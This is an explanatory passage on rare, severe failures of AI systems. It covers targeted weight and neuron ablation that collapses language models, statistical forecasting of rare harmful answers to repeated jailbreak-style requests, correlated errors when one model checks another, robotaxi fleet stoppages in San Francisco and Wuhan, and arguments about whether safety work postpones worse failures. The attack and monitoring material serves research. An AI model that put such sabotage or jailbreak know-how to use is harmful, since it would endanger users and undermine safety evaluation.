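The super weight multiplies a signal that is already large, and the huge signal that results persists through all the later layers. Without the super weight, the model gives far too much probability to words such as "the". In one example, the prompt said that summer is hot and then began a sentence about winter. The intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81 per cent as the next word. With the weight removed, the most probable next word was "the", at 9 per cent. Yu and colleagues found between one and six such weights in each of the models they list.

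Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found a related weakness in 21 models. Switching off between 3 and 45 critical neurons (the units that weights connect) made each model collapse, while switching off as many as 1,000 neurons at random did only gradual damage. The collapse could also be sudden. In one small model with four critical neurons, losing any three raised perplexity from 18 to at most 25, but losing all four raised it to about 1.6 million.

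Later work shows that the weakness varies between models. Subramanian and colleagues reproduced the collapse in five models using the super weights that Yu and colleagues had located. In five other models, they removed the largest weights instead, with no measurable effect. Those models are not necessarily safer, because Qin and colleagues had found critical neurons in one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Size alone may be a poor way to find the weights that matter. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that one model that handles both images and text collapsed after losing five neurons, while another withstood the loss of up to about 1,200. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that two targeted sign changes disabled a newer language model, which kept 70 per cent accuracy after 27 random ones.

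Carlson and Doyle list extreme sensitivity to design flaws as a feature of HOT systems, and these models clearly have it. Training may explain this sensitivity, because it improves a model's predictions while every weight is intact and so does not penalize heavy dependence on a single weight. Damage to such a weight is like a spark in the forest model that lands where none fell during the design.

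But hardening did not produce this weakness. Yu and colleagues found super weights in the same places before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Qin and colleagues also found the same critical neurons after further training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. There was no sign that later training made the weakness worse.

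*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) also counts against a simple version of thin protection. It examined what happens to a model's features, recurring patterns of activity inside it, when engineers delete weights to make the model smaller. Rare features survived much better than common ones in three model families. If training gave rare patterns the least protection, they should have disappeared first. This is only indirect evidence, because a rarely active feature is not the same thing as protection against a rare input.

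The dependence on a few weights also seems repairable. In *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post about a small model that had lost a super weight, a tiny patch recovered about 93 per cent of the lost performance. The patch spread the lost weight's function over other weights rather than restoring the weight itself.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, developed a way to spread out the dependence before faults occur. They first simulated random memory faults in a small language model 500 times. In most trials the model worked almost normally, but in 26 trials (5.2 per cent) its perplexity rose above 100, and in the worst it exceeded 6,400. They traced some of these collapses to faults in weights that multiply one unusually strong signal. That signal reached a strength of about 6, while its neighbours typically stayed below 0.2, so the same fault did about 30 times as much damage in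 those weights.

Liu and Chen's remedy mixes each strong signal with many weaker ones and adjusts the weights to match, so the model computes the same result as before, apart from rounding. For instance, a signal of 6 spread evenly over 900 channels would have a strength of only 0.2 in each. The researchers saw no collapse in tests of 1,000 random trials using this method, which also made the model harder to damage deliberately.

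On four models, the protection took up less than 0.6 per cent more storage and slowed text generation by 0.5 to 9.8 per cent. These overheads are small compared with the severity of the weakness it removed, which suggests that the models' fragility was not fundamental. However, Liu and Chen tested faults only in the main weights and make no claim about faults in the data that the protection adds.

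## Rare and severe failures of AI systems in use

Laboratory tests of AI models usually involve hundreds or thousands of inputs, but people send the most popular language models billions of requests a day. A failure that happens once in ten million requests would almost certainly not appear in the tests, but would happen hundreds of times a day in use.

How much an AI system's failures matter depends partly on how the chance of failure varies between inputs and partly on how much harm each failure does. A model might fail on half the requests of one rare kind and on no others, and do the same small harm each time. Another might fail equally often on every kind of request, but with one failure in a thousand doing more damage than the other 999 together. Only the second model has heavy-tailed losses like those recorded for fires.

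### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A language model's answers vary at random, so a request that it nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in ten thousand tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a request gets a harmful answer its elicitation probability. This probability shows how close a request came to getting a harmful answer, which an ordinary test can't show because it records only whether one answer was harmful.

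Jones and colleagues use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger set of requests. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods, suggests that the negative logarithm of the highest probability falls as a power law as the number of requests grows. In this invented example, each tenfold increase in requests cuts that logarithm by a third:

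| Number of requests | Negative logarithm (base 10) | Chance that the worst request gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.8 | 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues' method fits a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test. They tried it on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000.

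Some of the misses were large, so the typical error, averaged on a logarithmic scale, was still a factor of about 50. A simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution was typically off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method.

Small probabilities can also add up. If each of 500,000 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 39 per cent, although no single request looks dangerous.

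The method assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones, and Jones and colleagues checked it only on sets of requests at most about a thousand times as large as the test set. In terms of the optimized forest, it can forecast rare sparks that follow the expected pattern, but not the effect of a change in that pattern, such as an attacker who adapts to the model would cause. The main results also pool two Claude models with the base models behind them, so they do not show whether hardening made the risk more uneven.

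### Power laws from repeated tries

When a model can try each problem many times, the share of problems it has still not solved often falls as a power law in the number of tries. Attackers who repeat harmful prompts get a similar curve. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that this is puzzling. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each try, its chance of failing *k* times in a row is

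(1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law.

This happens because *p* varies between problems. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance on every problem. After 10 tries about 0.1 per cent of the problems remain unsolved, and after 100 tries practically none do. If *p* is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is the same, but the unsolved share after *k* tries is 1/(*k* + 1), which is 9 per cent after 10 tries and 1 per cent after 100. The share falls more slowly because the problems that remain are those with a tiny chance of success.

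Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent *b* appears if and only if the density of problems near *p* = 0 varies as *p*<sup>*b*−1</sup>. They checked this against records of language models attempting 128 mathematics problems and of attacks on several companies' models with 159 harmful prompts.

One model in the attack data, Llama 3 8B, did not show a power law. Attackers broke its defences on every prompt within the allowed number of tries, so it had no highly resistant prompts to stretch out the curve. The power law here therefore indicates that some prompts are very hard to exploit, and the model without it was the easiest to attack.

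This is another way to get a power law without optimization or a critical point. The power law describes the number of tries rather than the size of a loss, so its exponent gives no information about how harmful the failures are.

### The harm from each failure

To estimate the tail of AI harms, researchers would need a list of failures with every loss measured on the same scale, which incident databases seldom provide. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for the Chinese company Baidu, for example, describes a stoppage of at least 100 driverless taxis with no reported injuries. Anyone ranking that against a wrongful arrest or a data leak must first decide how to weigh the different harms. That choice can change the result, since blackout records fitted highly optimized tolerance (HOT) when researchers measured blackouts in megawatts but not when they counted customers.

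Reporting also skews the data on failures. Minor failures often go unrecorded, while dramatic ones attract attention even if they do little harm. Companies may keep their data private. California requires operators of driverless taxis to report every stop of two minutes or more in which a car needs outside help to proceed. Waymo, which runs such taxis in several American cities, claims confidentiality for the figures in its quarterly reports. Insurance claims have a common unit, money, but cover only insured losses.

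None of these sources is adequate for estimating α. A curve fitted to incident reports would reflect what people report as much as how harm is distributed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists estimating severity and likelihood among the areas with unsolved problems.

### The crash record of driverless cars

Crashes are easier to compare, because they fall into standard severity classes and human drivers provide a baseline. In June, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 220 million driverless miles than human drivers had in the same areas. Waymo later extended the comparison to the end of June 2026, for a total of about 271 million miles. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the differences and percentages it published.

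| Type of crash | Difference from human drivers | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 55 fewer (95%) | About 58 | About 3 |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 357 fewer (82%) | About 435 | About 78 |

Waymo's serious crashes fell more than its other crashes. If Waymo had made its cars safer in ordinary traffic at the expense of more rare, violent crashes, the serious ones should have fallen less than the others, or even risen. Three serious crashes are too few for a precise estimate, but even eight would have been 86 per cent fewer than expected with human drivers.

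Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review, that part of it was a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re, and that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance. A kind of disaster that has never happened in 271 million miles could still happen once every 90 million miles on average, since at that rate there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none over that distance. This calculation treats every mile as independent, which is unrealistic for hundreds of cars that run the same software in the same city.

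### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. If it is uncertain, it asks a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for an answer.

Waymo (2026) reported to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal. Answers took longer, and some cars sat waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. It reported 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though ordinary traffic and other drivers caused some of these. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself.

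SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this appears to be the number of stops, not cars. SFCTA also reports at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car, which matches the filing. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

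Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. It explains that the company introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

A small change in demand can overwhelm such a system. Suppose remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 25, the queue grows by five cars a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the last of them will wait 15 minutes. The queue stops growing only when so many cars are stuck that the rest send no more than 20 requests a minute. Stuck cars can also block others. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some robotaxis were blocking one another, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car separately.

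This failure came partly from a safeguard, because the cars stood still while they waited for a safety check. There were also too few remote workers for a citywide blackout. Waymo would not tell the city how many it has for each car, so outsiders can't judge how large the shortage was. Nothing in the company's account suggests that earlier, smaller outages would have reduced the danger by releasing stored-up load.

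The crash record also omits harm from the stoppages, such as the delay when a stopped car blocks an ambulance. Waymo's cars can therefore be more robust than human drivers at avoiding crashes and still be fragile because a blackout can stop them.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests for human help and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This should reduce gridlock, but also removes some human checks at intersections where the traffic lights have failed. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

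### Wuhan and later failures

A safeguard contributed more directly to a failure in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, about 80 to 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis lost contact with the company's cloud platform. The lost connection triggered the taxis' "minimal risk" rule, which made them stop where they were, including on major ring roads. Several vehicles ran into the back of stopped taxis. Some passengers were stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, and the emergency button and back-seat phone brought no help.

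Stopping is often the safest response for a single car with a fault, but it is far more dangerous when a hundred cars stop at once on fast roads. A draft Chinese standard completed in June 2026 would require driverless cars to choose a reasonable response without depending on remote help when communication is unreliable.

Waymo's later problems fit the pattern less well. Dozens of its cars got stuck in traffic after San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). On 11 November, California barred the company from freeways after three of its cars had entered the same construction closure. The state cited repeated incursions despite earlier corrections (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo replied that nobody was hurt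 and no cars collided. It also stopped using freeways in the rest of the country (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

A week after the ban took effect, Waymo paused its San Francisco service because several cars could not get through flooded streets and were holding up traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). None of these accounts attributes the trouble to a safeguard, though stopping at a flooded street may be the right decision for an individual car. The construction closure is a clearer example of several copies of the same software making the same mistake.

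### Why copies fail together

Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake whenever they meet the same conditions, whereas human drivers make different mistakes at different times. The cars may also depend on the same remote workers or cloud service.

Suppose each of 800 cars is stalled 1 per cent of the time. If they stall independently, on average eight are stalled at any moment, and the chance of finding 30 or more stalled is about two in a billion. If every stall comes from a cause that all the cars share, all 800 are stalled together 1 per cent of the time. The average is still eight, so a report of average reliability would not distinguish the two fleets. Shared causes can therefore produce very large failures even if the safeguards do not make any single car less reliable.

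Using models from different companies helps less if they have similar weaknesses. Suppose one model checks another's answers and each is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25 per cent of questions. If a third of each model's errors fall on the same questions and the rest are independent, the figure rises to about 1.8 per cent. The shared mistakes in Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions are some evidence of such overlap, but the test doesn't estimate how often models err together in ordinary use.

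Sharing software also has an advantage, because one correction can improve every car. Whether the fleet becomes safer over time depends on how well the operator finds and fixes shared faults before they cause harm.

### Do fixed tests make systems brittle?

Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, argue that one-off robustness tests encourage fragility. A developer may certify a system against a fixed list of threats, but attackers, users and surroundings keep changing, so passing the test can create false confidence. A system that meets no new challenges may also lose general abilities as its developers optimize it for a narrow task.

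Their formal argument compares the plan that looks best in the developers' model of the world with the plan that is truly best. The "robustness gap" is the difference in real value between the two. Suppose the developers overrate their chosen plan by at least 10 units, misjudge the best plan by at most 2, and rate their chosen plan at most 3 units above the best one. The gap is then at least 10 − 2 − 3 = 5 units.

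Jin and Lee also cite a theorem that, for any decision problem with at least two steps and three possible states of the world, one can construct a mistaken model that leads to a disastrous plan. They conclude that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in complex systems. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which does not show that developers actually hold such a model.

They call a system fragile if its average gap grows over time, and antifragile if the gap shrinks. ("Antifragile" is the writer Nassim Taleb's term for things that benefit from shocks.) Fragility usually means unusual sensitivity to particular disturbances, so a system with an unchanging weakness could be extremely fragile in the usual sense but not in theirs.

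There is good evidence that fixed tests can miss new failures. KataGo learned to resist one attack on its Go play, then lost to opponents trained to find others. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked during small outages but became inadequate as the company's operations grew. Neither case shows that the tests or safeguards made the system worse at handling unfamiliar situations, which is the stronger part of Jin and Lee's claim. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues can make a fixed test more informative about rare failures, but it doesn't account for changing conditions.

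Jin and Lee recommend repeated stress tests in simulations or on a small scale, benchmarks that include new attacks as they appear, and a shared register of AI vulnerabilities. They respond to the objection that developers already update their models often by arguing that new weaknesses may appear faster than patches. They accept that conventional safeguards are still necessary and that no method can guarantee steady improvement when threats change unpredictably. Frequent changes are also risky, as CrowdStrike's faulty update showed.

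### Could safety work postpone failure until it is worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a more radical argument. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

1. A serious safety failure is certain to happen. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
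2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not provide safety measures of this kind. The argument resembles the one about stored-up load, with the growing power of AI in place of fuel.

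One reply is that delay gives researchers time to learn how to prevent the failure, which would make the first premise false. Suppose the harm from a failure doubles every year, so that a failure now does 1 unit of harm and a failure in four years does 16. Waiting is worse if failure is certain, but better if four years of research reduce the chance of failure to less than one in 16, or about 6 per cent.

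Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve enough, because it depends on fallible programmers, regulators and equipment. Near-perfect safety also becomes harder and harder to achieve, while causing damage requires little precision. They add that if AI strengthens both attack and defence, even a short period in which attack is ahead could be disastrous. These are reasons to doubt that learning will succeed, but they do not prove that it will fail.

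The argument is also mainly about the first failure. In the same example, a system without safety measures might fail every year, starting now, and do 31 units of harm (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) by the fourth year from now. A single failure postponed until that year would do 16 units. An early failure reduces the total only if it makes later ones less likely or less harmful.

Cappelen and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that if withholding the chalk is right for one climb, it is right for every climb. But a climber who falls has to start again from the ground, whereas AI developers still have their models, computers and knowledge after an accident. A small forest fire can prevent a larger one by burning its fuel, but an AI failure removes nothing comparable unless people respond by stopping, slowing or changing development.

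Cappelen and colleagues consider whether a larger first failure would teach people more, but object that human institutions may be too slow to apply the lessons. That objection also weakens their own case, because slow institutions would learn little from an early, small failure too.

People can learn from much smaller failures than the disasters in the argument. Waymo added its alert for surges in requests within six weeks of the San Francisco blackout. Such lessons do not always prevent further failures, as California's complaint about repeated incursions into construction zones shows.

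The third premise is more plausible, at least in some cases. A good safety record can help a company expand, and a larger fleet can cause a larger stoppage. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AI that seems safe would attract more funding and so become powerful sooner. Safety would also increase exposure if people built houses in fire-prone brush because firefighters seemed able to protect them.

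This argument is weaker against measures that limit the damage from a failure. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such measures could prevent an AI catastrophe, and warn that some would also delay failure. But they accept that handles fixed to the cliff might be worthwhile, because the climber could grab them as she fell. For a driverless taxi, an equivalent might be a rule to pull over, where there is room, before waiting for remote help. The taxi would need help just as often but would be less likely to block an ambulance.
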